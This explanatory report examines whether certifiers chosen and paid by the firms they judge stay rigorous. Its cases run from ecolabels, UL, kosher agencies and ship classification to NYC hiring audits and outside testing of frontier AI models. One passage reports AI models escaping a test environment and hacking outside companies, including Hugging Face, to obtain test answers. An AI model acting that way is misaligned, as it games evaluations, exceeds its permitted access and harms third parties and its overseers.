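In one example, a firm that improves its environmental performance by *s* can charge a premium of ln(1 + *s*), the natural logarithm, which means that each further improvement earns it less. The improvement costs the firm *θs*. Its cost per unit, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1. If the NGO's label is the only one and requires an improvement of 9, a firm will join if

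ln(10) > 9*θ*,

or when its cost per unit is below about 0.256. That is 15.6% of firms. Multiplying the standard by the share of firms that meet it gives the average improvement across the whole industry.

| Labels available | NGO standard and share of firms | Industry standard and share of firms | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.0 (15.6%) | None | 1.40 |
| Industry only | None | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.93 |
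| Both | 9.0 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

When the industry introduces its own label, nearly half of the NGO label's members leave for the easier standard, while other firms that had done nothing make a small improvement. In this example the two effects cancel exactly. The industry also sets a weaker standard than it would without a rival, because the NGO's label has already attracted the firms that can improve most cheaply.

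The result changes if costs are distributed differently across firms. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry always weakened its standard in response to competition, while the NGO sometimes tightened its own and sometimes loosened it. Competition tended to harm the environment when most firms had similar costs, because the two labels were competing for the same members. It was more likely to help when costs varied widely, or when only a few firms could improve cheaply but most could not. Whenever the NGO loosened its standard, the environment was worse off than with the NGO's label alone.

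In the model, adding an NGO label to an industry label always helps the environment, but adding an industry label to an NGO label may not. Profits are higher with both labels than with the industry's alone, so the industry has a reason to welcome a rival label even when the environment doesn't benefit.

A stricter label isn't always better, because few firms may join it. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, part of an exchange with Lyon, argues that the more demanding labels from non-profit groups don't always have the greatest impact. In the model, a stricter standard also attracts fewer firms, but an NGO that maximizes total improvement already takes this into account. A real NGO might instead set its standard too high because its donors admire strict rules.

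Fischer and Lyon's model leaves out two forces that could be important in practice. The first is dependence on fees. Donations or trade associations fund the labels in the model, so neither label has to attract members to pay its bills. A label that depended on fees would have another reason to lower its standard. The second force, campaigning, works in the opposite direction. In 2005 a group of NGOs took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that compared the SFI to a fox guarding a henhouse. If such attacks drove customers away from the SFI's members, the SFI would have a reason to tighten its rules. The rivalry could then raise standards over time, even though the industry always weakens its standard in the model.

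We can't tell from the labels' popularity which force was stronger. By 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares of forest, while the SFI and other labels under the same international umbrella had certified 232 million. The less demanding group was larger, as we would expect from the model, but we can't infer from the amount of forest a label covers whether its rules have become stricter. Fischer and Lyon say that testing their predictions would require a substantial database on labels. To test the effect of campaigning, researchers would also have to compare successive versions of each label's rules, then check whether loggers changed their practices in the forest.

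## Private certifiers with better records

In American fire safety and kosher food, manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, yet the certifiers have kept good reputations for decades. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, gives much of the credit to competition between certifiers with brands to protect. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, interprets the fire-safety case differently. He argues that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) earned its authority while it had the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes.

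### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of the Chicago world's fair of 1893, where miles of electrical wiring ran through flammable buildings. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, then brought in an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The next year Merrill founded a testing bureau backed by insurers and some electrical manufacturers, according to an authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

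The insurers wanted accurate tests because they would have to pay if an approved lamp burned down a building. They investigated fires for signs that UL had passed a bad product, and required UL-approved materials as a condition of coverage. A manufacturer therefore had little to gain from finding a more lenient laboratory.

In 1916 (1917 by UL's own account), UL stopped relying on insurers' money and began to fund itself from manufacturers' fees. A manufacturer paid the same fee whether its product passed or failed, and about half failed. UL also refused to consult on failed products, which removed one way for a client to reward leniency. The number of products with UL labels rose from 50 million in 1915 to 500 million in 1922. This growth shows that the label was popular but not that UL's tests were accurate, since BF Borgers also gained clients quickly.

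The insurers stayed involved after UL switched to manufacturers' fees, so the switch isn't a useful natural experiment. They still paid claims for fires, held stock in UL and sat on the councils that reviewed its test results. UL didn't open its membership to people outside the insurance industry until 1968, so it answered to insurers for about fifty years after it stopped depending on their money.

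The insurers may never have paid for most of the testing. Merrill objected to press notices describing large annual contributions from them, and put their contribution at a quarter of a million dollars. Lytton gives UL's budget for 1905 alone as $300,000. If both figures are right, other income, presumably manufacturers' fees, covered most of UL's costs well before 1916. This supports Weil's view that it matters who bears the loss, but suggests that the party bearing the loss need not pay the certifier.

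Competition is harder to credit for UL's record. Lytton says that rival laboratories made UL protective of its brand, but also that UL was dominant enough to face accusations of monopoly. UL's own history describes a "quasi-monopoly" that began to weaken only in the 1970s. UL therefore built its reputation when it had little reason to fear losing clients to a more lenient rival. This fits Strausz's model, in which a monopoly certifier has the most to lose from a false pass.

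Funding from insurers is also a limited safeguard, because insurers focus on the losses they cover. UL's early fire tests helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resists fire, which benefited fire insurers, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it.

The evidence on UL's accuracy is mostly expert judgement, and Lytton acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for its performance. Lytton cites a study by Ross Cheit of private safety standards in the 1970s and 1980s, which found most of them reasonable and the rest more often too strict than too lax. Cheit also considered the laboratories' checks on products highly reliable, partly because the laboratories feared liability. However, in 1969 UL introduced a clause under which it expected manufacturers to reimburse it for losses from marking a substandard product, which would have reduced that fear.

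### Competition among test laboratories today

UL now has many competitors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, recognizes private laboratories that test products such as electrical equipment. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 of them and told manufacturers they could choose whichever suited them best. OSHA generally relies on outside bodies for the test standards, so the laboratories compete mainly over how they check products against those standards.

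OSHA's rule *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR) requires a laboratory to inspect factories and to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers whose products it tests. OSHA recognizes laboratories for five years at a time and audits them, and the laboratories pay for the audits. But OSHA's policy can let a laboratory that fails the independence requirement keep its recognition. The agency noted this in *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a 2014 notice in which it preliminarily found that a laboratory had failed the requirement.

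As competition increased, UL hired its first sales force in the late 1980s and worked to meet manufacturers' deadlines. In 2012 it moved its testing into for-profit businesses. Underwriters Laboratories presents the earlier changes as better service, which they may well have been, but a certifier starting to cater to its clients might describe itself the same way. Independent retests of UL-marked products from before and after these changes would be better evidence about the effects of competition than the first half-century of UL's history.

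### Kosher food

Shoppers can't tell by looking whether food meets Jewish dietary law. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not, and trade and consumer groups put the figure at 50% to 65%. Today more than 300 private agencies certify kosher food in the United States. Food companies choose the agency and pay it.

Kosher certification has better outcome data than UL. From 2005 to 2010, New York State's inspectors made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 factories, found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law and issued sixteen warnings. The Orthodox Union (OU), the largest agency, certifies about half a million products and takes action over roughly 50 misuses of its symbol each year, or about one for every 10,000 products. The OU's figure is weaker evidence because it includes only misuses the OU learned about.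 The state inspections were closer to back-checks, but New York dismissed ten of its eleven inspectors in 2011.

Lytton attributes this record partly to the way agencies depend on one another. If one agency carelessly approves a vanilla extract that contains a forbidden ingredient, ice cream and biscuits made with it and certified by other agencies could be non-kosher too. Those agencies therefore check the first agency's work and can reject ingredients it has approved. The maker of a rejected extract loses sales, so it has a reason to hire a stricter agency. As Lytton wrote for the Cato Institute, an agency that falls below the industry's standards "risks losing accounts to competitors".

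A chain of certificates isn't enough by itself, though. Rating agencies graded CDOs made from tranches that already had ratings, and errors still spread. Kosher certification also has unusually watchful customers. Of the 12 million Americans who buy kosher food because it is kosher, about 8%, or roughly a million, are religious Jews. Many of them read ingredient lists closely, report mistakes such as milk in a product labelled dairy-free, and pass on warnings about unreliable agencies. An agency that loses their trust has little to sell to food companies. The agencies also publish alerts about their own mistakes, which Lytton argues makes them more credible.

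The OU also weakened the link between a company's fee and the inspector's pay. Freelance rabbis had taken their fees directly from the companies they certified. The OU collected the fees itself and paid its rabbis a fixed salary, whether or not a product passed.

The agencies probably achieved less than the drop in fraud since 1925 suggests, because the early estimates were for meat and the recent data are for factories. Lytton points out that mass production made cheating less profitable. If kosher supervision adds $1 to the cost of a chicken, a butcher who passes off ordinary chicken as kosher saves $1 on every bird. A factory that pays $10,000 a year for certification and makes a million boxes of cake mix a year would save only one cent a box by cheating.

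Faith may also matter, because many people who work for the kosher agencies believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a serious sin. A bond-rating agency can't easily reproduce that belief among its staff, though it can copy the OU's salary structure.

### Ships that change inspectors

Classification societies inspect ships and keep them "in class" if they meet the society's rules. Insurers, charterers and buyers rely on these decisions, but the shipowner chooses and pays the society. If the society demands expensive repairs, the owner may try to avoid them by switching societies, a practice called class hopping.

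The practice drew attention after the tanker Erika broke apart off the French coast in December 1999. Four societies had classed the ship at different times, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika’s wake*. Another tanker, the Prestige, began to break up in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay in November 2002, according to ITIC's *Classification societies wire 2024* (2024). A sinking does not prove that an inspector was lenient, and neither does a change of society, since owners also change society for ordinary reasons such as the sale of a ship.

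*Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) used six years of port inspections covering 7,500 ships. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change their classification society and their flag (country of registration), especially if they had done so before. This is consistent with owners shopping for leniency, but it doesn't show that the new society was more lenient. Port inspectors consider a ship's society when deciding which ships to inspect, so an owner might move a bad ship to a society with a good reputation to attract less attention.

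By early 2000, members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) had agreed that a new society could certify a ship only after the owner had dealt with the overdue inspections and repairs that the old one had demanded. Owners could still switch societies, but class hopping benefited them less because they couldn't use it to avoid those demands. European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000) describes a proposal, made three months after the Erika sank, to apply these terms to every society recognized by the European Union, including those outside IACS. Societies would also have to tell port inspectors about overdue repairs. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) still sets duties for both the "losing" and the "gaining" society.

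Government inspectors separately check ships at ports and can detain dangerous ones. Authorities publish rankings of the societies based on the results, as Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* explains. A lenient society therefore risks a public record of the defects it missed.

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 874 repeat inspections and found that reported defects fell by 63% at the inspection after a port inspection. Some of that drop could have happened anyway, because a ship that happens to be inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time. Port inspectors also miss many ships. TradeWinds reports that more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. That figure alone doesn't show that inspections prevent accidents, since we would also need to know how many ships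 without incidents had gone uninspected.

The societies still compete for owners. ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* tells owners that the society is "mindful of the commercial pressures" they face and has streamlined its transfers. Lloyd's Register promises in *Transfer of class* to make the process "straightforward and seamless". An easy transfer is harmless if the old society's repair list is enforced, but enforcement is up to the new society, which has just won the client.

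### What the better cases have in common

The table compares the cases on the four decisions that make up an issuer-pays arrangement, except that it replaces control over unfavourable verdicts with the ability to spot errors.

| Certifier | Who chose it | Who paid it | Who could spot an error | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL before 1916 | Manufacturers, though insurers decided whether to rely on it | Insurers and manufacturers | Insurers | Insurers and fire victims |
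| UL after 1916 | Manufacturers | Manufacturers | Insurers, and later OSHA | Insurers and fire victims |
| Kosher agencies | Food companies | Food companies | Other agencies and observant customers | Observant customers |
| Ship classification societies | Shipowners | Shipowners | Port inspectors and the next society | Crews, insurers and coastal communities |

In the fire-safety and kosher cases, the people a false pass would harm could reject the certificate. Insurers could decline to cover a building, and observant customers could decline to buy a product. Many buyers of mortgage securities could also have refused, but they needed the AAA rating to satisfy a regulator. Coastal residents can't refuse a badly inspected tanker, so they depend on port inspectors to do it for them. Weil makes a similar point about AI, where many potential victims are neither developers nor customers, and therefore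 proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers.

Some of the other features Lytton identifies can't keep certifiers rigorous on their own. He lists strong brands and a market led by a few large certifiers, and five agencies control more than 80% of the kosher certification market. But Moody's and S&P also had famous brands and few large rivals when they gave AAA ratings to bad mortgage securities.

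Lytton chose fire safety and kosher food because certification seemed to work there, and he acknowledges that two examples can't support a general preference for private regulation. Studying two successful schemes doesn't show whether two in a hundred are reliable or ninety. He also mentions a private auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. To estimate how often private certification works, researchers would have to pick certifiers at random from a list such as the US Commerce Department's 2001 directory of 180 private certification bodies, then retest what they had approved.

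## AI audits so far

There is still little evidence about how well AI audits work. Most of it comes from New York City, which has required audits of hiring software since 2023. Researchers have studied the published reports but have not rerun the audits to check the figures. The evidence on security certificates consists mainly of accusations against one start-up, and most outside tests of the most capable AI models take place under confidential contracts. None of this evidence gives a rate of false passes like the one from Gujarat's back-checks.

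### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Employers can't use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias and they tell applicants about it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

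The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.9. A federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But anyone who wants to sue the employer can use the published ratio as evidence.

The employer chooses and pays the auditor, but applicants are the ones harmed if a biased tool rejects them. In practice, the employer also has a lot of control over whether anyone sees the audit result, because it decides whether the law applies to its software. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, and two employers using the same tool could disagree about whether the law covers it.

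For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, as a job-seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. In total, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was largely firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

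The employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided the rules didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer needed one.

### What the missing reports say about auditors

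The reports that Wright and colleagues did find were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But when Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study, *Auditing Work*, people in the audit business told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

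Lenient auditors could explain the favourable ratios, but so could honest auditors whose clients hide bad results. Suppose 100 employers commission honest audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If all 60 employers with good results post them and only four of the others do, about 94% of the published reports will show a ratio of at least 0.8. The public would see a similar share if every employer posted its report but auditors had inflated the ratios for most of the 40.

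Withheld reports are slight evidence that auditors are rigorous, because an employer has little reason to hide a flattering report. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have been hiding the result, or it may have stopped using the software in New York.

In a larger collection of audits, the auditors look less compliant with their clients' wishes. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, by 11 auditors. In 53% of these audits, the auditor reported at least one ratio below 0.8, and the client published this unfavorable result. Most ratios can still be above 0.8, because a single audit contains many.

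Employers also show little sign of changing auditors to get a better result. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, 13 of which were followed by a 2024 report, almost always from the same auditor. This is weak evidence, since an employer with a lenient auditor has no reason to switch, and nobody knows what happened in the other 12 cases.

### Audits that reveal very little

The evidence of poor quality is stronger than the evidence of favouritism. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

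Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it had advanced all 50 instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

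Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios reported. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

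One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the reports.

Much of this results from the rules. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and to leave people of unknown race out of the ratios. An honest auditor who follows these rules can produce an uninformative audit, just as an honest carbon auditor can approve too many credits by following a registry's method.

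But the rules also leave room for an auditor who wants to please the client. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance on choosing data is so thin that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor would not do so. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. The interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Some sold advice alongside audits, and two said that helping companies prepare for audits and other AI rules was more lucrative than the audits. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

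### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. The city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

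Some of the 17 violations concerned the quality of the audits or the independence of the auditors, and others concerned the data, the methods or the public posting. This breakdown comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, one of the most common auditors under the law. One company could account for several violations, so the figure doesn't mean that half the audits were bad. The Comptroller's staff judged the published audits but did not test the software again, so their review was closer to an American inspection of company auditors than to a back-check.

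The city took its list of 32 companies from researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had found audits online, so the list left out employers that posted nothing. Enforcement otherwise relied on complaints, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. An employer worried about its results was probably safer posting nothing than posting a bad audit.

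The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it mostly handled complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the review. In August 2026, a legal note for employers from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the review's "significant enforcement gaps".

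### The accusations against Delve

Many business customers ask a software company for proof that it protects their data. The usual proof is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses the company's safeguards, or a certificate under the international security standard ISO 27001. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that used AI to help companies get these documents quickly.

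In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused the company Delve of making up evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver described the audit firms as "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. An analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found prewritten conclusions. Captain Compliance says a package cost as little as $6,000 to $15,000, far less than established auditors charge.

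Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports resemble one another because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. This is a reasonable explanation for identical descriptions of, say, a password policy. It is a poor one for identical test results at companies with different systems. A conclusion in a draft also proves little until someone finds out whether the auditor had done the testing by then. (The New York hiring audits contain a similar puzzle. Several employers posted what appear to be the same results for the same vendor's tools, which may be perfectly legitimate because the law lets auditors pool data from different employers.)

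Clients including the start-ups Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, and Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. These events hurt Delve's business, but they don't prove that its clients' certificates were false.

If the accusations are true, Delve is a case of catering with an intermediary. When a client buys a package, the platform may choose the auditor, and an audit firm that depends on the platform for work has a reason to approve the platform's clients quickly. The client may not know that the audit is worthless. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates could themselves face liability.

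The case involves ordinary data security, not the safety of AI models, and one accused company is too little evidence to estimate how common false certificates are. It is still relevant to AI developers because some of the leading ones also hire SOC 2 auditors.

### Who controls tests of the most capable models

METR and Apollo Research are small non-profits that test leading AI models for dangerous behaviour or abilities. Apollo concentrates on whether models deceive people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on such evaluations. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo, so they know the field well but also have an interest in seeing it grow.

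These organizations generally get their money from both philanthropy and payments by AI companies. The developer decides whether an evaluator gets access, to which model and for how long. As of January 2026, evaluators usually worked through the same kind of interface as customers. They rarely got access more than a few weeks before a model's launch, and sometimes had only days to test it. They almost never saw the training data or the model's internal workings.

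Developers also strongly influence what the public learns. Confidential, individually negotiated contracts set the scope of the work and the right to publish. The results most often appear in a "system card", the document a developer issues with a new model. Many system cards include little about the outside testers' methods, and Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers.

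Some arrangements have been better. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its Claude models might commit sabotage. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the developer's redactions were reasonable, which is useful to readers who can't see the confidential material. But these were voluntary pilots, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

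### How access can bias an unpaid evaluator

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to that developer's next model. Suppose such an evaluator has a 95% chance of being invited back after each evaluation, and the first refusal ends the relationship. It can expect 19 more evaluations. If one blunt report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 70%, and later chances stay at 95%, the expected number falls to 14.

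In Strausz's model, the prospect of future work keeps a certifier honest, because no one will pay for its certificates if buyers distrust it. When an evaluator depends on the developer for access, the developer decides who gets future work, so the same prospect can make the evaluator more lenient. This also fits Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment, in which payment alone made no detectable difference.

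An evaluator could soften a harsh sentence about the current model without being greedy or dishonest. Its staff may sincerely believe that public safety will benefit more from testing the next model. Brundage and colleagues add that bad publicity may also make evaluators hesitate, since a developer that suffers for an honest report may disclose less next time.

Reputation gives evaluators a reason to stay rigorous, because donors, governments and other researchers could stop relying on an evaluator known for going easy on developers. But a softened report is hard to spot without seeing the first draft or the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe a pressure on evaluators but do not measure how often evaluators give in to it. A good test would compare what evaluators wrote before and after the developer commented, but that requires access to the drafts.

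### Common terms for evaluators

In December 2025 METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and four other organizations, but not Apollo, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If a report states who paid for the evaluation, what the evaluator could see and who could change the text, readers can at least judge how much to trust it. Common terms could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, because developers would gain less by looking for an evaluator that asks for fewer rights.

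The forum can't make a developer grant access, though, and a developer that dislikes its terms can hire an evaluator outside the forum. Disclosure also does less to stop an evaluator from softening its own findings, as with catering in bond ratings, than to stop a developer from hiding them. Brundage and colleagues call AEF-1 and similar efforts promising but say they lag behind the practice of older industries.

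Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how much these evaluations can leave out. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found earlier break-ins by its models at three other companies. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access.

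Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both support a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers. Their claim about disclosure is slightly overstated for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public. It is stronger for Anthropic, because nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

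Neither incident is evidence that an outside evaluator was lenient. Evaluators mostly test the model a developer gives them and see little of how the company runs its own experiments. Even a completely independent evaluator could have missed a test environment left open to the internet, unless its contract allowed it to inspect that environment.

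## Who chooses and pays AI certifiers under new laws

Governments have begun to set rules for the outside bodies that check AI developers. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. California will approve certifiers called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to use one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the very largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO. The European Union's AI Act requires outside certification for some AI systems, but not for the most capable general-purpose models.

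The table compares four of these arrangements. The two FRONTIER columns follow the bill as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026.

| | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | EU AI Act, notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted | Bill | Bill | Enacted, with rules phasing in |
| Compulsory? | No | For large developers | For very large developers | For some high-risk systems |
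| Who chooses the certifier | Developer | Developer | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer, among approved bodies |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, by implication | Developer |
| Who gets the report | No rule | Developer, then government and public | Government and developer at the same time | Developer, while authorities and other certifiers hear of refusals |
| Who re-checks it | No set procedure | No set procedure | Commerce Department can order a repeat | Public authorities can test systems |
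| Can victims sue the certifier? | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies | Almost never | Ordinary law applies, and certifiers generally need insurance |

The developer chooses the certifier under all four laws. The laws differ more in what happens to an unfavourable report and what a careless certifier stands to lose.

### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose designation as IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the developers it assesses.

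An IVO may accept payment from a developer at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the certifier still has an interest in being hired again, which was the problem with the heater laboratory that the manufacturer chose. A market rate may also be too low to pay for careful work, as it was for factory audits in Gujarat.

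SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment or send it to the state. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report which developers it passed or failed. Suppose a developer hires three IVOs in turn, and the first two find its safeguards inadequate. Under SB 813 alone, the developer could publish only the third assessment, and the IVOs wouldn't have to reveal the other two in their annual reports.

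The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. But it has no duty to repeat any of the IVOs' assessments, so it would have to learn about a bad assessment in some other way. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the technology, but they will help shape the criteria for the bodies that judge them.

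Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The article's reference to California's "new audit requirements" could mislead readers about SB 813, which expressly lets developers operate in the state without an audit.

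### How SB 813 lost its liability defence

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers much more in return for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a plan for the state's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise.

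The enacted law has no such presumption. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose an AI system gives a worker dangerous instructions and the worker is injured. A certificate would have given the developer a presumption in its favor under the 2025 version. Under the enacted law, the developer can still cite its audit, but the worker's lawyer can reply that the auditor spent only two days on it and never tested the part that failed.

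This affects what kind of certifier a developer will look for. A certificate that provides a legal defence is useful even if the certifier is lenient, as AAA ratings were for regulated banks. If the audit only counts as evidence, a careful one should help the developer more in court than a careless one. But a developer that doesn't expect to be sued has only a weak incentive to choose a careful auditor.

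Later versions of SB 813 replaced the Attorney General with a new state AI commission and the proposed certifiers with IVOs. For a time, the bill would also have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed. Legislators then dropped the commission, which GovBuddy's summary still describes, and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. The state Senate approved the amended version by 37 votes to none on 30 August, although some commentary from July 2026 treats the bill as failed.

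### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to StateScoop, the act requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models). The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

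The Illinois law requires covered developers to be audited every year, so they can't avoid a bad audit by going without one, as they can in California. But as with company audits, the requirement doesn't by itself stop a developer from looking for a more lenient auditor. Connecticut and Virginia are taking smaller steps, with a pilot in Connecticut and a study in Virginia.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

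Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, lists two more sponsors from each party. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill comes from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

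The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two audit requirements. The first covers "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows that framework. The auditor wouldn't need a federal licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

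The second requirement covers "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. In addition to the yearly audit, they would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and practices are good enough. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to do one week of safety testing before each release and does so, the yearly auditor can report that it complied, but the IVO would have to decide whether one week is enough.

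The bill sets a common standard for IVOs. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each IVO would propose its own methods, which the government would approve when it granted the licence. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for combining one public standard with competing certifiers that can improve their methods.

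The standard leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and an accident with it would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of an accident is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected loss is $30 billion. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about which estimate is right, and the developer would have a reason to hire the one with the lower estimate, much as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings shopping.

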